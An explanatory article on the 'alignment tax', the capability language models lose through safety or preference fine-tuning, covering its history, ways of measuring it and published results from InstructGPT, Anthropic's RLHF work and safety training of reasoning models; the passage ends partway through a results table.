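# The alignment tax in fine-tuning: does improving one skill of a language model degrade others?

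## What is an alignment tax?

An alignment tax is the capability that an AI model loses through training meant to make it safer, more helpful or more obedient. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests more reliably after such training but solve fewer mathematics problems. Some researchers extend the term to cases where training on one skill, such as mathematics, makes a model worse at another, such as coding. Both effects appear in the later stages of a language model's training.

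### Training stages and benchmarks

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer a question. Developers then change its behaviour with further training, known as fine-tuning or post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training pushes it towards the ones that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its prediction serves as the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answer by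 checking it against a known result or running the code that the model wrote. Developers use RLHF mainly to make assistants helpful and harmless, and RLVR mainly to make them better at tasks like mathematics and programming. Current models usually go through both.

Researchers measure how fine-tuning affects a skill with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of problems the model gets right. A few benchmarks recur in work on mathematics, coding and related skills.

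| Benchmark | Domain | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | mathematics | Solve problems from a hard US school competition, each with a whole number as its answer |
| MATH500 | mathematics | Solve 500 competition problems from a larger collection |
| LiveCodeBench | coding | Solve recent programming-contest problems, which the organisers keep adding to stay ahead of training data |
| HumanEval | coding | Write short Python functions that match a description and pass tests |
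| MBPP | coding | Write beginner-level Python programs |
| GPQA | science | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| IFEval | instruction following | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count |

### From a planning concept to a test score

The idea of an alignment tax predates today's chatbots and at first had little to do with benchmarks. A 2022 blog post, *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, and the term's popularity to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that aligning a general AI would add significant development time. Christiano, in a talk published in 2020, asked what to do about such a tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Alignment tax* summarises the answer as a choice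 between two approaches. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them or helping them coordinate so that they all do. The other is to reduce it, through research that makes alignable algorithms more competitive or existing algorithms easier to align.

In this early usage, the tax was the extra cost, of any kind, of an aligned AI over an unaligned one. The wiki entry *Alignment tax* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and no useful AI. According to the entry, the truth is probably somewhere in between. The discussion could go little further because one of the two systems being compared was always hypothetical.

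Language models made a modest version of the comparison possible. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. Its main intervention, rather than training, was a prompt of 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers ran the same tests with and without the prompt.

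On HumanEval and a similar Python test, the prompt made small models significantly worse and made the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size. Askell and colleagues found a similar drop when they fine-tuned models to behave as if the prompt were present. Formatting quirks changed the Lambada score much more than the prompt did, which is a reason for caution about any small tax. They reported these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so researchers have allowed for the possibility of a gain almost from the start. They also warned that heavier interventions than a prompt might still reduce performance.

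### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, separated the kinds of cost in a 2022 post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment: researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

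Leike gave rough estimates of the last two. Developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, cost perhaps 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, its base model. Most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time of the post OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three because it could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect this speedup to solve the problem, since more capable models will at some point need new alignment techniques.

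The performance tax is the one that fine-tuning experiments measure. Leike defined it by comparing an unaligned pretrained model, which has performance $Z$ on a capability $X$, with a more aligned model, which has performance $Z'$. If $Z' < Z$, there is a performance tax on $X$. A model that drops from 60% to 57% on a coding benchmark has a three-point tax on coding but may have none on science questions. InstructGPT's first version lost performance on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. Leike also suggested expressing such losses as the extra compute needed to make up for them.

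Leike argued that losing even a few points of performance matters because companies compete. Suppose several companies have about equally capable pretrained models, and one loses performance on $X$ by aligning its model more thoroughly. Customers who care about $X$ then have a reason to switch to a less aligned model, which gains market share. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, particularly where customers use a model through a programming interface and can switch suppliers easily. One example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more restrictive safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. Leike granted that this was only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways too. Enforced universal standards would remove much of the competitive pressure, but even a company without rivals would have some reason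 to avoid the tax, because a less capable model is worth less to its customers.

The argument is weaker for models that aren't being sold, so how much tax is tolerable depends on what the model is for. Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research. If the computing for that research would cost 1% of what it costs to develop the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to only 11% of that development cost.

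### Negative taxes

If $Z'$ is higher than $Z$, the tax is negative, and alignment training has made the model better at $X$. This is also called an "alignment bonus" or "alignment windfall", but *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines a windfall differently, as an investment that a company expects both to help with alignment and to improve its bottom line within 3–12 months. Under that definition, alignment training could lower a model's benchmark score and still count as a windfall if customers liked the model more.

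*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 LessWrong essay by Cameron Berg and co-authors, argues that such gains might be more than a curiosity. Its main example is RLHF. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released was far more useful than the base model and also better aligned. Every leading AI company had adopted RLHF to some degree, and Berg and co-authors suspected that this was partly because a company that skipped it would fall behind, a motive that had little to do with catastrophic risk. They concluded that if researchers could find alignment techniques that also raised capability, companies would adopt them out of self-interest, without needing to be persuaded.

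Readers of the essay objected that this stretched the term, and their best objection concerns the baseline. One commenter doubted that a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone would be any less capable than one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and expected it to be more capable because it would refuse less. If so, harmlessness still carries a tax when measured against the helpfulness-only model. Berg and co-authors answered that improving capability is integral to how RLHF works, and that GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than refusals. That is true, but it does not answer the objection. Both sides can be right, because one compares the aligned model with the base model and the other compares it with a model that had the same training minus the safety part. Leike's definition uses the base model, which makes negative taxes fairly easy to achieve. Leike thought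 the tax on everyday usability was already strongly negative, given that most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size.

Another reader pointed to two quantities that share the name. One is how much, on average, effort spent on alignment reduces a model's usefulness. The other is how much harder it is to build the nearest safe AI of transformative power than the nearest dangerous one. The first can be negative while the second stays positive. A higher benchmark score after RLHF shows a difference between two versions of one model, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to build a safe version of a much stronger system.

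*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* discusses a more dismissive objection, that RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning, so calling its side effects a "tax" is a category error. The post accepts this as a fair point but maintains that the experimental results still need a vocabulary. It compares alignment to car safety. Early cars were so dangerous that making them safer was part of making them useful, and only later did safety features begin to make driving less pleasant. If alignment follows the same course, a negative tax today is poor evidence about the tax on later systems.

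### The strict and the broad sense

Researchers have used the term loosely enough that Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, could find no earlier mathematical definition of it. In practice most of them subtract one score from another. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes this out as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the parameters of the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for its parameters after safety training. A positive result is a tax and a negative one a gain.

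Young proposes something more ambitious, a quantity that researchers could compute before any alignment training. The proposal treats the model's internal state as a point in a space of many dimensions and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in that space. If $v$ is the safety direction, with length 1, and $P_C$ is the projection onto the space that the capability directions span, the tax rate is

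$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v \rVert^2,$$

a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the safety direction is at right angles to every capability, and training can move the model towards safety without touching them. Young interprets 1 as the case where any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. But squaring throws away the sign. If the safety direction coincides with a capability direction, $\tau$ is also 1, and by Young's own equations the two then rise together. So $\tau$ is better understood as a measure of how entangled safety and capability are, with the direction of the effect left open.

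The score difference is the more common definition, and its meaning depends on what was done to the model between the two measurements. In the strict sense, the model went through alignment training. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the term this way, for cases where people like a model's answers more but its results on other language tasks get worse. So does *CONGRAD* (2025), which equates the tax with what a model forgets after RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The method proposed in *CONGRAD* slightly improved scores on two knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

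Other papers use the term more broadly. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024) studies the causes of the alignment tax in ordinary instruction tuning, which is SFT on a general mix of instructions and answers. This is a borderline case because following instructions is part of being helpful. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) applies the term to all of post-training. It compares base models with their finished versions on questions of grammatical agreement in many languages. In all six model families, the finished version lost more items than it gained, by ratios from 1.4 to 1 up to 5 to 1. Post-training of current models usually includes substantial work on mathematics and code as well as on safety and politeness, so this comparison cannot show which part caused the losses.

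In its broadest sense, an alignment tax is any loss in one skill caused by tuning on another, even when the tuning has nothing to do with alignment. Most papers on mathematics and coding instead use the terms "interference", "forgetting" or "seesaw effect", where one skill improves as another gets worse. These terms are better for such cases. If a model writes worse code after training on mathematics, safety training didn't cause the loss, and counting it as an alignment tax would overstate how much skill models lose by being made safe.

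In the strict sense, the alignment tax is the capability a model loses when it is trained for safety and human preferences. Whether mathematics training harms coding is a question about cross-domain interference, a loss in one skill caused by training on another. The choice between training one model on everything and combining specialists, which are copies of a model that each learn a single domain, is also about interference. Positive transfer is when several skills improve together. The comparison between RL and SFT is mostly about forgetting, the loss of an ability the model had before, whatever the later training was for. Measurement, causes and protective constraints concern both senses of the tax, because safety training and mathematics training can each shift a parameter that coding depends on, which lowers the coding score.

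## How is the loss in other skills measured?

The loss is usually measured as the difference in test scores before and after training, so it depends on which tests are chosen. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) averages this difference over general tests that don't overlap with the alignment data. With overlap, practice on similar questions could raise some scores and offset losses on other tests in the average.

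*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for bad behaviour that emerges after fine-tuning, averages the changes in score on three tests: multiple-choice science questions, arithmetic word problems and IFEval, which tests instruction-following. It leaves the arithmetic test out of comparisons between domains if the training data was mathematics. It treats a fall of more than 5 points together with a rise in misalignment as a warning that the model may have become less capable as well as less aligned.

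### Extra computing

A three-point loss may be trivial or serious, and you can't tell which from the score difference alone. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* instead measures the tax in computing. If a model needs T% more computing after alignment to answer questions as well as before, its tax is T%.

One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and some selection method keeps the best. If the aligned model needs two answers per question to match the old model, its computing doubles, which is a 100% tax. Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, for which the post gives a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. It should be 3 × 10% = 30%, because best-of-4 adds three answers to the one the model would have written anyway, and the tax in the first example includes only the extra computing.

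This measure is easy to convert into money, but it requires a reliable way to pick the best answer. It also gives no finite number when the model has lost an ability so completely that more attempts don't help.

### Loss against gain

A model that barely changes in training will lose very little, so a small loss is impressive only if the training also improved the target skill. A trade-off curve plots each trained model as a point, with the gain on one axis and the loss on the other. *Preference Data Selection* measures the gain on pairs of answers the model has not trained on, by how often the model gives a higher probability to the answer that people preferred.

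The scores in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* provide an example. The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Averaging its results on four safety tests and six general tests gives these points:

| Version of the model | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| After SFT on safety data | 85.4 | 53.7 |
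| The same, with its parameters blended with the original model's | 73.6 | 55.5 |
| After SFT on safety data mixed with general data | 68.4 | 52.0 |

Neither plain SFT nor the blended model beats the other, because one is safer and the other is more capable. The model trained on mixed data is both less safe and less capable than the blended model, so there is no reason to choose it based on these two averages alone.

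Dividing the side effects by the gain takes fewer training runs than drawing a full curve. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) measures how far training a model towards one value shifts its other values, per unit of improvement on the target value. Raw shifts aren't comparable between interventions of different strengths, because a stronger intervention usually has larger side effects.

### The Transferability Index

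Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a similar ratio for mathematics. For each test they calculate the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the score before training. They average these gains over a group of tests to get $\Delta R$, and then define the Transferability Index as

$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other tasks}}}{\Delta R_{\text{mathematics}}} \times 100.$$

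A positive index means that the other tasks improved along with mathematics. Huan and colleagues calculate one index for other reasoning tasks, such as coding and science, and another for "non-reasoning" tasks. The non-reasoning tasks cover conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), instruction following (IFEval) and spotting made-up facts (HaluEval).

They trained three copies of one base model on mathematics, one by RL and two by SFT. The RL model's score on AIME 2024 went from 13.0 to 55.7, a relative gain of 328%. Its gains on the other three mathematics tests were 309%, 45% and 21%, so the average is 176%. On the non-reasoning tests its average gain was 52%, and 52 divided by 176 gives an index of about +29. The same calculation for all three models gives:

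| Training on mathematics | Mean relative gain in mathematics | Mean relative change on non-reasoning tasks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | +176% | +52% | +29 |
| SFT on answers with long reasoning | +157% | −65% | −41 |
| SFT on answers without long reasoning | +18% | −45% | −250 |

The third model lost less than the second, even though its index is by far the worst. Its index is so low mainly because it gained so little in mathematics, and dividing the loss by a small gain gives a large negative number. The index is a fair measure of how much a model lost in other skills per unit of mathematical improvement, and by that measure the third model did do worst. But it is a poor measure of total loss. If the third model's mathematics score had fallen slightly, its index would have been positive even though the model had got worse at everything.

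Relative gains cause a second problem, because a test with a low starting score can outweigh the rest. The RL model's CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the model's index falls from +29 to about +5.

The index for other reasoning tasks is even more lopsided. On ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about planning, the base model scored 10.7 and all three trained models scored between 65 and 70. That is a relative gain of more than 500% for each trained model, while no gain on the other three tests exceeds 37%.

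| Training on mathematics | Index for other reasoning, recomputed | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|
| RL | +84 | +15 |
| SFT on answers with long reasoning | +86 | −0.5 |
| SFT on answers without long reasoning | +742 | −25 |

Huan and colleagues print different values for two of these, +79.6 for the RL model and +68.6 for SFT with long reasoning, but neither follows from their own scores. The second is identical to that model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. With the corrected values, SFT with long reasoning is slightly ahead of RL, but removing ACPBench puts RL clearly ahead, so this index can't be used to determine which method transfers better. A loss in coding is also not visible in the index, since both SFT models did worse on LiveCodeBench than the base model despite indices of +86 and +742.

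### Problem-by-problem comparison

A benchmark score can stay the same while the model forgets some answers and learns others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares results question by question. Forgetting is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. The usual before-and-after loss is forgetting minus backward transfer, so a model that forgets 15% of the answers and learns another 15% appears unchanged. Harmon and colleagues argue that this matters particularly for knowledge, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

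Lucky guesses complicate the count. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will show 25% forgetting, though neither knew anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model which doesn't know the answer picks evenly among the $k$ options. There is then one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones, so a model with accuracy $a$ got $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. The forgetting to expect from chance alone is the share of lucky answers before training times the share of wrong answers after it:

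$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

The corrected figure is raw forgetting, $F$, minus the amount due to chance, with negative results set to zero. If accuracy on four-option questions drops from 80% to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10%. Chance accounts for (0.2 / 3) × 0.3 = 2%, so the corrected figure is 8%. Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't match their formula.

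The correction also assumes that a model's guesses before and after training are independent. But a model may well repeat the same guess, in which case chance produces fewer flips and the formula subtracts too much.

The same method can track a model through training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested checkpoints saved during SFT and RL runs. Models answered up to 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the last one. Some of this is probably luck as well. A model that solves a question half the time will almost certainly get it right at one of many checkpoints, and still has an even chance of getting it wrong at the last.

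*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) instead compares the problems that specialists in five domains learned to solve with those that models covering all five learned to solve. The overlap was greatest in mathematics. In the other domains, the general models had partly learned to solve different problems, which their total scores could not have shown.

### Prompts, answer formats and length limits

Every one of these measures depends on the test marking answers correctly, and fine-tuning can disturb this without affecting the skill. A common cause is the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a base model on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying. The training template told the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. They then tested the model with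 this template and two others. The two coding tests came out as follows:

| Model and test template | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| After, with the training template | 51.8 | 60.4 |
| After, with Qwen's usual chat template | 64.4 | 63.8 |
| After, with a plain template | 3.0 | 61.0 |

The template determines whether puzzle training appears to have destroyed the model's ability to write beginner-level Python, damaged it moderately or left it intact. On MBPP, the skill is most plausibly intact, since a model that had lost it could not score 64.4 under any template. The HumanEval loss is harder to attribute to the template because the score stays below 70.1 under all three. Even so, the comparison isn't quite fair, because Li and colleagues give only one score per test from before puzzle training, rather than one for each template.

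The version that started from a chat model was even more sensitive to the choice of template. It scored 73.2 on MATH500 with the training template and 1.8 with Qwen's. Testing it only with Qwen's template would have suggested that training on logic puzzles had removed nearly all of its math ability.

Marking rules can also make a model seem to have lost a skill it still has. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a form of DPO and tested it on extracting details from financial filings. Partway through training, its measured accuracy fell to 61.6%. But the model had begun to write "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse, and when Yuan counted such variants as correct, accuracy was 98.8%. Harmon and colleagues found similar problems with answer formats in models trained heavily on code. Some models put their answers inside Python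 programs, and others answered multiple-choice questions with a number when the marking program required a letter.

Some of the losses that Huan and colleagues found may be of this kind. HaluEval asks whether a text contains made-up facts, so guessing should get about half the questions right, but the two SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%. The likelier explanation for scores this far below chance is that most of their answers were in a form the marking program couldn't read. This may still matter to a user, since an answer in the wrong format can be useless, but a loss in following instructions is much easier to repair than lost knowledge.

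Length limits matter most for models that reason at length. A problem counts as wrong if the model reaches the limit before answering. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model used about 18,000 tokens per AIME problem on average. Li and colleagues limited their models to 8,192 tokens, which would have cut off many answers as long as the Qwen model's. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists limits between 3,000 and 32,768 tokens in published AIME results. Under a tight limit, training that makes a model reason for longer can appear to reduce its skill.

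### Noise

AIME has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so changing the random seed, the number that starts those choices, can change the result on several questions. If a model has an even chance on each of 30 questions, the standard deviation of its score is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the smallest tests. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), one 7-billion-parameter model scored from 41.7 to 61.7 on AIME 2024, depending on the seed.

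Other settings add to the variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, moved scores by up to 15%. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved AIME scores by up to 8%. Li and colleagues report AIME scores of both 20% and 10%, a difference of three questions, for what appears to be the same puzzle-trained model with the same template.

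Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such tests. Fewer may not be enough. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* averaged eight answers per question, and the small Qwen model's score on one competition still ranged from 20.4 to 27.1 across three seeds. Its average over four competitions varied much less, from 34.0 to 35.3, so using more questions also helps. Neither remedy accounts for the randomness of training itself, and measuring that requires training the model several times.

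Noise can also hide a real loss. If a test is too small to detect a five-point drop, a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the model kept the skill. Yuan therefore used equivalence testing, which requires evidence that a skill was preserved. Before the main experiment, Yuan chose to treat changes of less than 5 points as negligible. A skill then counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay entirely between −5 and +5 points.

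Yuan trained the model with eight different seeds. Its score for extracting details from filings fell by an average of 0.55 points, which passed the test. Its score for writing structured commands for software tools fell by 3.5 points and failed, because one of the two intervals Yuan calculated extended below −5. Better marking and statistics removed one false loss, but the 30-point fall in sorting questions into five categories was real.

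### Baselines and averages

The measured loss also depends on which model is the baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines the tax relative to a pretrained model, but its experiments start from chat models that their developers had already post-trained. The experiments therefore measure the loss from additional safety training, but not any loss from the earlier post-training.

Base models have the opposite problem, because they often fail tests for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Li and colleagues' base model scored 0.27 on a set of logic-grid puzzles before training on code and 31.24 after. It had probably just learned how to present an answer rather than transferred a skill from code, because the chat version of the same model started at 31.50 and reached only 32.14 after the same training. Harmon and colleagues similarly attribute much of the improvement in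 base models after reasoning training to better instruction following.

Finally, an average can rise even when most of the individual scores fall. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* summarises ten safety and capability tests as a mean relative gain. For Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary safety SFT produced a mean gain of 20.2%, although six of the ten scores fell. The score on one safety test, WildChat, rose from 15.8 to 50.0, and without that test the mean is −1.6%. The paper advises relying on the individual scores.

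Benchmarks can't detect a loss in a skill they don't test. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the model trained by RL on all five domains together improved on all nine benchmarks. But it became worse at judging, from its own reasoning, whether its answer was right. Its average score on that task fell from 83.3 before RL to 58.1 after.

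## What does training for safety and human preferences cost in capability?

Some of the earliest detailed figures come from OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts and ranked answers that models had written. GPT-3 then went through SFT on the written answers and RLHF based on the rankings. OpenAI tested the models on public benchmarks before training and after each stage. These are the scores of the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few solved examples:

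| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answer questions about a passage, or recognise that it has no answer | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| DROP | Answer questions about a passage that require counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of connected questions about a passage | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate French into English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |
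| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a text | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

By the end of RLHF, the model had lost 7 to 18 points on the reading and translation tests and 3 points on HellaSwag, but it had gained 10 points on RTE. The share of its answers that were both true and informative also rose from 25% to 75% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

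Some of the loss may come from a change in style. The reading and translation scores depend on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can score lower even when it is right. However, the solved examples should have shown the model what kind of answer to give. RLHF also caused only part of the loss. Without solved examples, SFT alone lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8, and RLHF then lowered it to 13.1.

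Most customers probably cared little about these losses. Only about 18% of their use of OpenAI's models was for question answering and classification, while about 57% was for open-ended writing and brainstorming. OpenAI also mixed some pretraining data into the RLHF of the final InstructGPT, which undid most of the losses. In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred that version's answers to those of GPT-3.

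### Does the tax shrink as models grow?

A month later, Anthropic's researchers reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They trained models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Contractors chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. The researchers then used RLHF to train the models for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

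After RLHF, the small models got worse on a wide range of tests, a loss that Bai and colleagues call severe. The 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on average across seven tests of knowledge, common sense and word prediction, but only when the prompt had no solved examples. With examples, they did about as well as before. This suggests that RLHF mainly taught them to work out what kind of answer was wanted, which solved examples also make clear.

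The results in coding followed the same pattern. Bai and colleagues applied ordinary RLHF, in which the human feedback contained almost no code, to models already fine-tuned on Python. HumanEval scores fell for the small models and rose for the large ones. The gain was modest, and adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt produced a slightly larger one. When the prompt contained buggy code, the models with RLHF did no better than those without it.

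It would be easy to conclude that the tax disappears once a model is large enough, but OpenAI's figures show the opposite trend. These are the points that GPT-3 models of three sizes lost between the start of training and the end of RLHF, again with solved examples:

| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
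| QuAC | 4.2 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |

The largest model lost the most on all four. The two companies mostly used different tests, which could explain part of the disagreement, but both used HellaSwag. OpenAI's largest model lost 3 to 4 points on it, while Anthropic's large models improved.

The feedback data is another possible explanation. Bai and colleagues note as a caveat that Anthropic's contractors had mostly talked to models with 52 billion parameters, so the replies they judged were the kind the largest models would write. A small model learning from this feedback had to move further from its usual behaviour, and it may have lost more capability for that reason rather than because of its size.

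Larger models did show less conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues studied this conflict in preference models, which score answers during RLHF. Models trained only on helpfulness data did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. A larger model is probably better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, so it can apply a different standard to each.

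### Forgetting as the reward rises

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the loss of capability throughout training, rather than measuring only the total loss before and after. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions, and used the result as their baseline. This baseline removes the ambiguity in OpenAI's figures, because any further loss must come from the preference training.

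They then trained the model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data in ten rounds. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer for each prompt, and the model was trained to reproduce those answers. The researchers tested the model's common sense on four multiple-choice benchmarks, its reading comprehension on SQuAD and DROP, and its translation from French to English.

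As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common sense scores rose at first and then fell. The size of the tax therefore depends on when training stops, and so does whether common sense shows a loss or a gain. A developer who tested only common sense early in training would have reported that alignment improved the model's capability.

Lin and colleagues also tried stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters and training only a small set of added parameters. All three reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward. Averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise between the two.

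### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can disrupt this process. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model made from a Qwen chat model. They trained it with five passes of SFT over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers.

The researchers used two sets of answers. Each answer in DirectRefusal has the same short passage of "thinking" followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain have long reasoning followed by a safe answer. To measure safety, the researchers gave the model 1,000 new harmful prompts and used a moderation model to count the harmful replies.

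| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful replies, but it left the model worse on all three tests than the chat model it was made from. SafeChain lowered test scores much less, but it also reduced harmful replies much less. The first two rows show that reasoning training had made the model less safe, more than tripling the rate of harmful replies. Part of the safety training's effect was to undo that increase.

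Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when one kind of training follows the other. Their results for two other reasoning models, made from the same Qwen model, fit this conclusion less well. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's model by only 1 point and reduced its harmful replies from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its rate of harmful replies went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so at least some of the alignment tax is a loss of capability with no gain in safety.

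The source of the training data may explain the difference. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the SafeChain answers, so they probably resembled what DeepSeek's smaller model would have written. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why the loss with SafeChain was small. The length of the reasoning seems to matter less than DirectRefusal's bad results imply. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. DirectRefusal's reasoning was both short and identical every time, which may have taught the model to stop thinking about questions.

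The safety training was also harsh, because it included no ordinary questions. DeepSeek's report on R1, its flagship reasoning model, describes a final stage of RL meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning.

### Newer safety methods

More recent methods reduce capability less. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several on DeepSeek reasoning models of three sizes. STAR-1 is SFT on examples of reasoning about safety. TARS and Alpha-Align are RL methods designed for safety, while PPO and GRPO are general RL algorithms, which the researchers used with a single reward for safe responses. SAVeR² is the researchers' own method. The table gives the change in average score on AIME 2024, MATH500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

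| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
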